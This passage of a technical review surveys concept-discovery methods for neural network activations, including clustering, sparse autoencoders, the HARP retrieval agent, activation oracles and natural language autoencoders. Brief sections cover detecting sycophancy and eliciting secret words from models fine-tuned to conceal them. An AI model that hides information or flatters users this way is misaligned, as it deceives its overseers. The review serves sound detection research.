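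*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to every layer of seven models. Depending on the model, between 43.6% and 72.4% of groups matched a standard category. The two multilingual models had the highest match rates, partly because they split words into many small pieces, which produced more groups of words that shared only a sequence of letters. A higher match rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more about grammar. Sajjad and colleagues could describe most of the unmatched groups by combining three existing categories.

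### Who decides what is on the map

Dalvi and colleagues set the number of groups by hand because two standard methods for choosing it gave unreliable results. They wanted to avoid having many groups with more than 1,000 words or many with fewer than five different words. Sajjad and colleagues report that their results were consistent for other numbers of groups. This supports their overall figures, but individual groups still merge or split as the number changes. With few enough groups, percentages and amounts of money would have formed a single group of decimals. Reading the tree at several levels reduces this problem.

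Memory is a harder limit. The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of activations, so doubling the corpus quadruples the memory. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 activations take about 400 GB. With the same scaling, the 26 million activations in Balasubramanian and Feizi's search corpus would take nearly 7 million GB. Because of this limit, the map of BERT leaves out many words, including all the function words, so it cannot show distinctions that BERT makes only among the omitted words.

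People also have to name the groups, and the names they have already seen may influence them. In the study of BERT, annotators in later rounds could choose from labels produced in earlier rounds. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes an annotation website that automatically suggests labels from standard linguistic categories. This saves people from labelling nouns by hand, but someone who sees the suggestion "cardinal number" may be less likely to notice that all the numbers are percentages.

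After people have named the groups, analysts can use them as a labelled concept dataset. To add new words to their groups, Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each word to the group with the nearest centre, but this worked poorly because the groups had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the groups did better, with a precision of 75%, and they kept only its most confident assignments. The resulting dataset has 997,195 labelled words, which analysts can use to train ordinary probes for concepts found by clustering.

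The groups can also help explain a single prediction. The method in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) finds the words in a sentence that contributed most to the prediction, matches each word's activation to an existing group, and uses a language model to summarise what the group has in common with the sentence. For the word "trump", the group shows whether the network represents it as a verb or a name, which highlighting the word would not show. In one example, two networks gave a word the same correct label, but its activation matched a group of measurement units in one network and a broad mixture of words about finance in the other.

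### A learned codebook

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, avoid the memory problem by training a small network to do the grouping. The network keeps a codebook, a list of about 400 vectors, and works through the activations in small batches:

1. An encoder converts each activation **h** into a vector **z** of the same length.
2. The method finds the codebook vector **e** nearest to **z**, by Euclidean distance.
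3. A decoder tries to rebuild **h** from **e** alone, giving **ĥ**.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + 0.25 ‖**z** − **e**‖².

The first term rewards codes that preserve information about the activation. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the code it receives.

Each codebook vector follows a moving average of the vectors assigned to it. Suppose a code is at (2, 0) and usually receives ten activations per batch. If the next ten average (4, 0), the code moves 1% of the way toward that average, to (2.02, 0). Codes that receive no activations for a while restart at activations that the codebook fits badly. After training, the words assigned to one code form a group, and the average of their encoded activations is the group's concept vector.

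With 500,000 activations from film reviews, the method took about nine minutes and used 2.5 GB of memory. K-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, took seven minutes and used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets.

Yu and colleagues compared the quality of the groups by projecting a group's concept vector out of the activation that determines a classifier's answer and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changed. Their method caused the largest change in six of the nine model and dataset combinations they highlight. The improvement was clearest in Llama and Qwen, which generate text. When Llama judged film reviews, their method changed its confidence by 0.060, compared with 0.041 for hierarchical clustering and 0.023 for K-means. The three methods differed very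 little in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The codebook removes the memory limit, but the analyst still has to choose its size, and every activation still belongs to exactly one group.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

For images, the best-known method of this kind is ACE (automated concept-based explanations), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It removes the need for labelled concepts from TCAV, the method that measures how a concept affects a classifier's output:

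1. Take about 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cut each into segments at three scales, from large pieces showing whole objects to small ones showing textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a normal input, pass it through the classifier, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Group the activations with K-means and discard segments that are far from the centre of their group.
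4. Treat each group as a set of concept images and rank the groups by TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 classes in an image classifier. Some results were predictable, such as the importance of the word "Police" for recognising police vans. For basketball, the most important group showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. With TCAV, an analyst would have had to think of jerseys before testing whether they mattered.

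The groups were also easy for people to interpret. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six segments 99% of the time when the other five came from an ACE group, and 97% when they came from a hand-labelled concept. In another test, segments from a class's four most important groups were pasted at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, which suggests that the groups contain much of what it relies on.

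Step 3 makes the groups cleaner but can hinder discovery. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van, which the method should discard as unrelated. It would discard a rare but important shortcut in the same way, so the discarded segments are worth keeping and looking through. Later work has sped up step 4, and *FastCAV* (2025) still uses ACE as one of its test cases.

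### From one group to several parts

A photograph of a retriever on grass shows both a dog and grass, but in a clustering its activation has to go in one group. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this restriction, and the alternatives to it, with a single formula. Put all the activations in a table **A** with one row for each input, and look for two smaller tables such that

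**A** ≈ **UV**ᵀ

The columns of **V** are concept vectors, and each row of **U** contains the weights for summing them to approximate one activation. The methods differ in their constraints on **U** and **V**.

| Method | Restriction | How it describes one activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | Each row of **U** has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | One group |
| Principal component analysis | The concept vectors are at right angles | Positive or negative amounts of all the vectors |
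| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers in **U** or **V** | A sum of parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes **U**, with few non-zero numbers in each row | A sum of a few parts from a large dictionary |

Suppose again that a layer has one axis for "dog" and one for "grass", with a dog indoors at (1, 0), a sheep on grass at (0, 1) and the retriever on grass at (1, 1). If K-means groups the retriever with the indoor dog, it represents both photographs by the centre of their group, (1, 0.5), which has half as much grass as the sheep photograph. Non-negative factorisation can represent the retriever exactly, as one part "dog" plus one part "grass". *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that networks trained on labelled concepts can also describe inputs as sums of concept vectors with non-negative weights.

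In one widely used image classifier, Fel and colleagues found that principal component analysis reconstructed the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for K-means. But its concept vectors changed much more than the other methods' vectors when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the images, which makes those concepts less credible as discoveries about the network.

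Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested whether people could understand the results. Participants saw a highlighted part of a photograph and chose which of five concepts that part belonged to, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Classifier and images | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | Principal components |
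|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday objects | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The difference between factorisation and clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, so the case for factorisation rests more on its lower error than on clearer concepts.

CRAFT, a method from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), applies non-negative factorisation to the activations of random crops from all the photographs that a classifier assigns to a class. These include photographs it has misclassified, because the aim is to explain the classifier rather than the labels. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have blended several things into one. In one example,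 a classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people clearing snow.

The CRAFT paper tested the method's usefulness by asking people to predict a classifier's answers after seeing explanations, then dividing their accuracy by that of people who had seen none. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. The scores were 1.15 and 1.05 for fossil leaves, and 0.87 and 0.78 for two kinds of fox, where people did worse with either method than with no explanation.

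### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also describes an activation as a sum of parts, but its dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers. In the basic design, an encoder computes a strength for each direction, and a decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

**u** = max(0, **W** **a** + **b**)

**â** = **c** + u₁**d**₁ + u₂**d**₂ + … + u_m**d**_m

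Here **a** is the activation, **d**₁ to **d**_m are the dictionary directions, each of length 1, and the vectors **b** and **c** are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of them except **a** to reduce

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

Training a sparse dictionary minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the error in rebuilding the activation from the dictionary's directions. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the directions' strengths to zero, with a weight λ that the analyst sets. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep only the k largest strengths. A direction together with its strength on each input is usually called a feature.

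Suppose the dictionary contains **d**₁ = (1, 0) for "dog", **d**₂ = (0, 1) for "grass" and **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for "dog on grass", and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as 3**d**₁ + 4**d**₂ or as 5**d**₃. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the objective is lower with the single combined feature. A search through the "dog" feature would then miss this photograph. Like the number of clusters, the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty affect which concepts an analyst finds.

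Training needs no concept labels, and the features come out without names. To label a feature, software usually collects the passages or images that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what they share. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for language models that offers this kind of labelling, along with K-means, non-negative factorisation and five kinds of SAE. A description based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, or may reflect the corpus more than the feature.

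The main advantage of an SAE over clustering is that several features can be active at once. For "bank" in the sentence about the flooding river, an SAE could have one feature active for rivers, another for singular nouns and a third for words that follow "its". Clustering puts the word in a single group, and the property that varies most in the corpus tends to determine which one.

Clusters and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are difficult to compare fairly. When Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with an SAE on a Qwen model, they grouped words by their single strongest SAE feature. Projecting out the codebook's concept vectors changed the classifier's confidence by 0.296 on film reviews, compared with 0.058 for the SAE's vectors. The codebook also did better on news and toxic comments. But keeping only the strongest feature discards most of the SAE's information about a word, so the result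 mainly shows that a cluster works better than a single SAE feature.

### Regions with directions of their own

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two ideas. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides representation space into regions, as clustering does, and gives each region its own small set of directions. It models an activation in region k as

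**x** = **μ**_k + W_k**z** + noise

where **μ**_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its ten directions, and **z** lists how far the activation lies along each of them. K-means supplies the starting centres. Training then adjusts the centres, directions and sizes of all the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

Regions can be long and thin, so an activation doesn't always belong to the one with the nearest centre. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and region B is centred at (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes. The activation (3, 0) is closer to B's centre, but its probability density is 0.032 under A and 0.022 under B. If the two regions are equally common, the activation has a 60% probability of belonging to A.

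They trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of several layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A typical narrow region covers the word "National" in different contexts. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. Moving it along one of the region's directions makes "League" and "Football" more likely, and another direction does the same for "Commission" and "Congress". A broad region covers films and books, with directions for fantasy, television comedy and spy stories.

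In Gemma, a larger share of the regions were narrow when the mixture had more regions, so its activations seem to group mainly by token. Llama's regions stayed mostly broad even with 32,000, which suggests grouping by meaning. The same search by example could therefore return repetitions of the query word in one model and passages on the same subject in the other. A language model assigned most of these labels, and Shafran and colleagues checked a sample against graduate students' judgements. Neither the students nor the model often chose "no pattern", as expected from Bolukbasi and colleagues' results.

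A concept can also extend over several regions, so an analyst who reads one region at a time could miss the wider concept. For 61% of the tested regions, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise lie in a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

### The mixture compared with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each method's description of an activation is interpretable to a person. They split the activation into the parts that the method adds together, labeled each part as interpretable or not, and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. If an SAE uses features with lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the first is interpretable, the score is 4/10 = 0.4. The average score was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for existing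 SAEs.

That is a large difference, but the two methods were tested differently. For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether a ready-made description, based on the feature's strongest examples, related to the passage. A feature with a poor description would fail even if it represented something coherent. For the mixture's local part, people compared the activation's nearest neighbours in its region with the most distant members, and accepted the part if the neighbours shared a concept that the distant members lacked or showed much less. The second test is a search by example, so it is probably easier. The mixture also has only two parts to interpret, and the sample was 50 activations per method. It would be fairer to judge both methods by reading neighbours, and to include random directions as a control.

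The results from changing activations are more convincing because they don't depend on descriptions. One benchmark tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that determines a particular answer, such as which continent a city is in. For each method, a filter trained on the benchmark's labelled examples selects the relevant components.

| Model and task | Mixture | SAE | Best supervised method |
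|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 80.2 | 64.9 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 70.5 | 65.6 | 91.7 |

In the multiple-choice task, the method has to find where the model encodes the position of the right answer. When the method used only the centres of the regions, Gemma's score on this task fell from 80 to 39, but its score for continents was almost unchanged. Assigning each activation to a group therefore preserves the continent but loses much of the information about the answer's position, which would be a serious weakness in an ordinary clustering.

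### Concepts from seed words

All of these methods learn groups or directions from the activations. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, skip this learning step and keep only the sign of each number in an activation. When they did this to the final activations of four language models, the models kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy at ranking the correct next token among their top five predictions.

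Their method combines search with clustering. It runs each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and stores the resulting pattern of signs. Then it takes one token as a seed and finds the tokens whose patterns differ from the seed's in the fewest positions. For "France", these neighbours include Paris, Rome, Spain, Germany and some French words. The method then clusters the neighbours by their signs at the positions where they differ from one another. This separates names for the capital, such as "Paris" and "Parigi", from other countries, such as "Spain" and "Italy", two groups that readers would have to spot for themselves in an ordinary list of neighbours.

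Repeating this for every token removes the need to choose a query. The method keeps a cluster if its members share more signs than a comparable random group would, and merges clusters from different seeds if they overlap enough. Each resulting catalogue contains between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts, depending on the model and whether the signs come from its token vectors or a later layer.

These totals may overstate the number of distinct concepts. Two clusters merge only if the tokens they share make up at least 90% of their combined tokens. A typical cluster has about 18 tokens, and two clusters of that size that share 17 have an overlap of 17/19, or 89%. They would count as two concepts even though each has only one token that the other lacks. Nalagatla and colleagues also report that the sign patterns distinguish a cluster's members from random tokens almost perfectly, but the method chose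 those members because their signs agreed.

In a separate test, the method very accurately detected nearly all of 175 categories, including animals, emotions and professions. The test used 50 hand-picked words per category, so it shows that signs carry information about known concepts but doesn't show that the search finds new ones. Rotating the representation space would change the signs, but not ordinary neighbour lists and clusters.

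## Retrieval by a language-model agent

Someone still has to work out what the items in a neighbour list or cluster have in common. Balasubramanian and Feizi give that job to a language model in a method they call HARP (hypothesis-driven agentic retrieval and probing). The method is "agentic" because the language model chooses each step, including what to search for next, after seeing the results of the last one. HARP trains no new network. The agent uses a database of stored activations and a few operations from linear algebra.

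### How HARP searches

The agent is GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, and it searches Balasubramanian and Feizi's corpus of 26 million activations. It never sees the text that produced the activation under study, so all its evidence about that activation has to come from the database. To discover concepts, it works as follows:

1. **Search.** HARP subtracts the corpus mean from the query activation, projects out the top ten principal components, and retrieves about ten stored activations with the highest dot products. The agent reads the snippets of text around them.
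2. **Hypothesis.** The agent names a concept that several snippets share.
3. **Concept vector.** It computes a difference of means between snippets that show the concept and snippets that don't. If it has no suitable contrast, it can subtract a vector of zeros, which leaves the average of the snippets that show the concept.
4. **Projecting out.** It removes the concept vector from the query activation.
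5. **New search.** It searches with what remains. If the same theme comes back, it tries different snippets, or replaces the single direction with three to five principal directions fitted to a larger set.
6. **Next concept.** Once the theme has gone, it looks for another in the new results.

The fifth step, which has no equivalent in an ordinary neighbour list, tests whether the concept vector accounts for the similarity that produced the list. It doesn't test whether the agent named the concept correctly. If the agent labels snippets about coastal towns "fishing", the vector built from them will still remove their shared theme.

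The agent also has to return a fixed number of concepts. It is instructed to keep a concept that still fails the removal test after both remedies, rather than leave a gap. A reader would need the agent's search record to know which concepts in the final list passed.

### One round with small vectors

Suppose a layer has three dimensions, and the query activation minus the mean is (4, 3, 6). If the stored activations vary most along the third dimension, HARP sets that coordinate to zero and searches with (4, 3, 0).

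| Snippet | Stored activation | Score in first search | Score after removing "fishing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod quotas | (5, 0, 1) | 20 | 0 |
| Trawler licences | (4, 0, −1) | 16 | 0 |
| Tax credits | (0, 5, 2) | 15 | 15 |
| Capital gains | (0, 4, −2) | 12 | 12 |
| Football results | (−1, −1, 5) | −7 | −3 |

With the third coordinate left in, football results would have scored 23 and trawler licences only 10.

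The top two snippets suggest fishing. Their average is (4.5, 0, 0), so with zeros as the contrast, the concept vector scaled to length 1 is **d** = (1, 0, 0). Projecting it out of the query **q** gives

**q** − (**q** · **d**)**d** = (4, 3, 0) − 4 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 3, 0)

The fishing snippets now score 0 and the tax snippets come first. The query may have come from a text about taxes on fishing, and the agent has found both topics.

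The removal can fail if the contrast is poorly chosen. According to the agent's instructions, other retrieved snippets usually make the best contrast, but here those would be the tax snippets, and tax is also part of the query. The concept vector would then be (0.71, −0.71, 0), and removing it would leave (3.5, 3.5, 0). Cod quotas would tie with tax credits for first place in the new search, showing that the removal had failed.

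Removing concepts one after another causes a different problem when their vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for tax is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting it out of (0, 3, 0) leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 0), which reintroduces fishing with the opposite sign. HARP avoids this by starting from the original query each time and subtracting the combination of all accepted vectors that best fits that query.

### Activation oracles

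Balasubramanian and Feizi compare HARP with SAEs and activation oracles. For the SAE, they list the features that fire on an activation, favour the rarer ones, look up their descriptions on Neuronpedia, and have a language model answer from them. As in Shafran and colleagues' comparison, a poor description can lower the SAE's score.

An activation oracle skips the descriptions and answers questions directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the method adds the activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

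**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖

Training used about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the position an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about labelled texts, and 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model had received. The oracles could also answer questions about fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data.

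Users can ask an oracle any question without preparing a concept list, but the oracle gives no evidence for its answer. HARP provides snippets that let a reader check the basis for the agent's answer, "fishing". Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and produce an answer even when there is little information to base it on.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on new tasks. In one test, a language-model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. The researchers worry mainly about text inversion, where an oracle may reconstruct the words near an activation and answer from those, which anyone with the transcript could do. To control for this, they took identical phrases from a model's reasoning about complete problems and problems with a missing fact. The oracle gave the same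 classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

The oracles did better on some other tasks. They detected a slight artificial push towards pirate talk before it showed in the model's text. They also beat a text-only baseline at choosing why a model was about to backtrack, though that test had only 15 questions. A conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also asking the questions without supplying an activation, because an oracle may be able to answer them without one.

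In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply that some of the near-chance results reflect poor calibration. In their test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle that kept answering "No" had an accuracy of 0.50, but the relative strength of its "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUROC for their own sycophancy test and got 0.60.

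Their other objection matters more for HARP. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the last activation and 2.10 given the last 50. A comparison that gives the oracle only one activation may therefore understate how well it can perform. Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles and found a way to filter out wrong answers. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that appeared in at least eight runs, 94.3% of those were right, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the cases.

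*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. One model learns to write out the text behind an activation, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone. For activations from a Llama model, this method scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. A user can read the reconstructed text, as with HARP's snippets, but the model may have invented some of it, whereas HARP's snippets are real passages, though from other documents.

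### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need questions with known answers for training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the need for such questions by using a pair of language models. A verbaliser turns an activation **h** into a written description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation **ĥ**. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² small. The idea is the same as in an SAE, except that a paragraph of English replaces the list of feature strengths.

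Starting from untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another language model. They measured quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.7. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

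In one of their cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

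The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records might name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) cites an evaluation in which nearly every description contradicted the surrounding text at least once.

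Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction doesn't make a description true. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, the two models could in principle use "a king's speech" for activations about royal archives and still produce an excellent reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased or translated the descriptions, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the models don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording. The descriptions could still be false, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is translated.

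*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests the usefulness of activation descriptions by asking Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. So the descriptions brought out information in the activations that was missing from the model's direct answers. Longer training improved reconstruction but made some of the paper's test results worse, which supports the view that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful.

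Balasubramanian and Feizi did not compare HARP with these autoencoders.

### Finding the topics of a text

The discovery test used activations from Wikipedia articles and from summaries of bills in the US Congress. Each method produced a list of concepts for a document, and language models judged how much of the document's specific content the list covered. HARP's coverage score was at least 1.6 times that of either of the other two methods.

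This does test search by example, because the agent had to find the topics without a list of candidates. But the judges compared each list with the document, and a list that describes the document well may describe the activation poorly. The judges were told to give no coverage credit for generic concepts such as "phrases related to legal definitions", and many SAE descriptions read this way. If a layer strongly represents legal phrasing, an SAE description of that phrasing is correct but still gets no coverage credit.

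HARP's instructions suited the task well. The agent was told to look for concepts that describe the whole text, given "Law and Crime", "Education" and "Castles" as examples, and told to skip themes based on punctuation or common words. Someone looking for unexpected properties of a layer would need different instructions, and the coverage scores don't show how well HARP would do with them.

### Tests that supply the concept

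In the other tests, the agent used different sets of tools, and in two of them it didn't search the database at all.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE | Did HARP search the database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, all negatives (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | No |
| Concept detection, hard negatives (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | No |
| User's gender (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 | No |
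| Secret words (score) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.51 | Yes |

For concept detection, each method received the name of a concept and scored texts for its presence. HARP's agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept, computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and scored each text by its highest dot product with that vector. This is a small probe whose training examples come from a language model. It shows that an agent can replace the person who builds a labelled concept dataset, but the concept is still named in advance.

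HARP's lead was largest on hard negatives, which are texts about something closely related to the concept. There were only 48 of these across ten concepts. For a concept with five of them, ranking one above all the positives instead of below them would lower that concept's AUROC by 0.2 and the ten-concept average by 0.02.

The comparison also put the oracle at a disadvantage, because it received one activation averaged over the whole text, while HARP and the SAE used the highest score at any token. Averaging dilutes a concept that appears at only a few tokens. Bazzani and Mossing saw this with their autoencoders, which recovered fewer secret words as they averaged over more tokens. Averaging, rather than a failure to tell related concepts apart, may account for some of the oracle's drop from 0.877 to 0.756.

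Balasubramanian and Feizi also added concept vectors to a model's activations to steer its output. Language-model judges scored the output from 0 to 2 for combined relevance to the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. HARP's vectors averaged 0.20 and the SAE's 0.02. Even HARP's score means that most of the steered text was unrelated to the concept or the prompt, or read badly.

The gender test used versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume the user was male, or female, without saying so. HARP's agent again knew which concept to look for. It built a vector from sentence pairs containing "she" and "he" and applied it to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at words like "I" and "my". The oracle did better than HARP on prompts that asked directly about the user, but worse on ordinary questions.

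### Secret words

Only one of these four results, the one on secret words, depends on a database search. Researchers had fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about one word, such as "moon" or "salt", without saying it. For prompts like "Hint me", each method received an activation from the start of the model's turn, before it had written anything. HARP's agent made one search, read ten snippets and guessed the word from their common theme.

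The oracle was right 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. With 20 words and ten prompts, the oracle's lead over HARP comes to 14 guesses out of 200. HARP matched or beat the oracle on "blue", "book", "moon" and "rock".

According to the paper's abstract, HARP outperforms both rivals on "secret elicitation", which covers both gender and secret words. This is true only for gender. HARP's simple average across the two is 83.5%, below the oracle's 85.5%.

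All these scores depend heavily on the set-up. Karvonen and colleagues had reported 21% accuracy for their oracle on the same 20 models. They gave it activations from an entire prompt, but found that a single activation from the start of the model's turn works better on this task. Balasubramanian and Feizi used that position and also counted related words as correct, so "fire" would count for "flame". This is fair for testing whether a search finds the right theme, but their 80% doesn't mean that the oracle named 80% of the words.

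Natural language autoencoders can also find these words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. The resulting descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. An analyst could try the same positions when choosing queries for a database search.

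### The "lossy database" argument

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe a trained SAE or oracle as a "lossy database", meaning a compressed copy that has lost some of the original data. To train one, researchers run a great deal of text through a network and compress what they learn from the activations into a dictionary or a set of weights. HARP keeps the original data and searches it when needed. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude from these results that, if the search does as well as the trained methods, there is no evidence yet that those methods extract anything more than their training data already contained.

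The secret-word result is their best evidence that the oracle's advantage is largely due to retrieval, since one search achieves most of the oracle's score. But two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. If fine-tuning moves the activation towards the network's usual representation of "moon", a search will find passages about the moon, and an oracle can name the moon without having stored any such passages. It would help to know whether the two methods fail on the same words and prompts.

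A more direct test would index and search the activations that the oracle was trained on. HARP's corpus came from a different collection of documents, so the experiments compare retrieval from one collection with training on another. They also used different models to interpret the two methods' outputs, with GPT-4o mini interpreting HARP's snippets and GPT-5 nano interpreting the SAE's descriptions. All the results come from versions of one model, Gemma-2-9B, and language models did much of the scoring.

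The paper's discussion is more careful than its abstract, treating the results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not an upper bound on what trained methods can do. It also calls for benchmarks that would require trained methods to find something retrieval can't. The evidence seems to go no further than that, but it is a good reason to try a database search before training anything and to include one as a baseline when testing a new method.

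A text-only baseline is just as necessary. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), language-model agents predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with access to an oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools sometimes pointed to the right cause, but they misled the agents often enough to cancel the benefit. The test may miss the cases where activations are most useful, because anyone can check the effect of an edit by running the edited prompt. HARP has not been compared with a text-only baseline, and in its discovery test, a language model given the bill could presumably list the topics.

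### What the database leaves out

HARP requires no training but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it needs a large database of activations from one chosen layer. Nearly half the original documents were ordinary web pages, which helps explain why searches on the congressional bills failed until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal texts.

Being able to fix this without retraining is an advantage over an SAE or an oracle. But the researchers knew what to add because they knew that the queries came from bills. An analyst with a puzzling activation has no such clue, and a search always returns the nearest ten snippets, however far away they are. The agent has to fill its list, so it may build a plausible concept from them.

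If most of a query vector's length remains after the agent has projected out every concept on its list, the database may be missing something important, or the concepts may be wrong. In the fishing example, removing the first concept vector from a query of length 5 leaves a vector of length 3, or 60% of the original length. HARP has a tool that measures this fraction, but the agent is instructed not to base decisions on it. That makes sense for naming topics, since a vector can leave a large remainder and still capture a real theme. An analyst worried about gaps in the corpus should look at the figure anyway.

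A small corpus may also have only one document on a subject, in which case all ten snippets may come from it. The agent's instructions warn about this and suggest either skipping the concept or giving it a more general name, such as "regional industrial history" for snippets about textile mills in one Welsh town. The general name might be right, but to confirm it the analyst would have to add documents about industry in other regions and search again.

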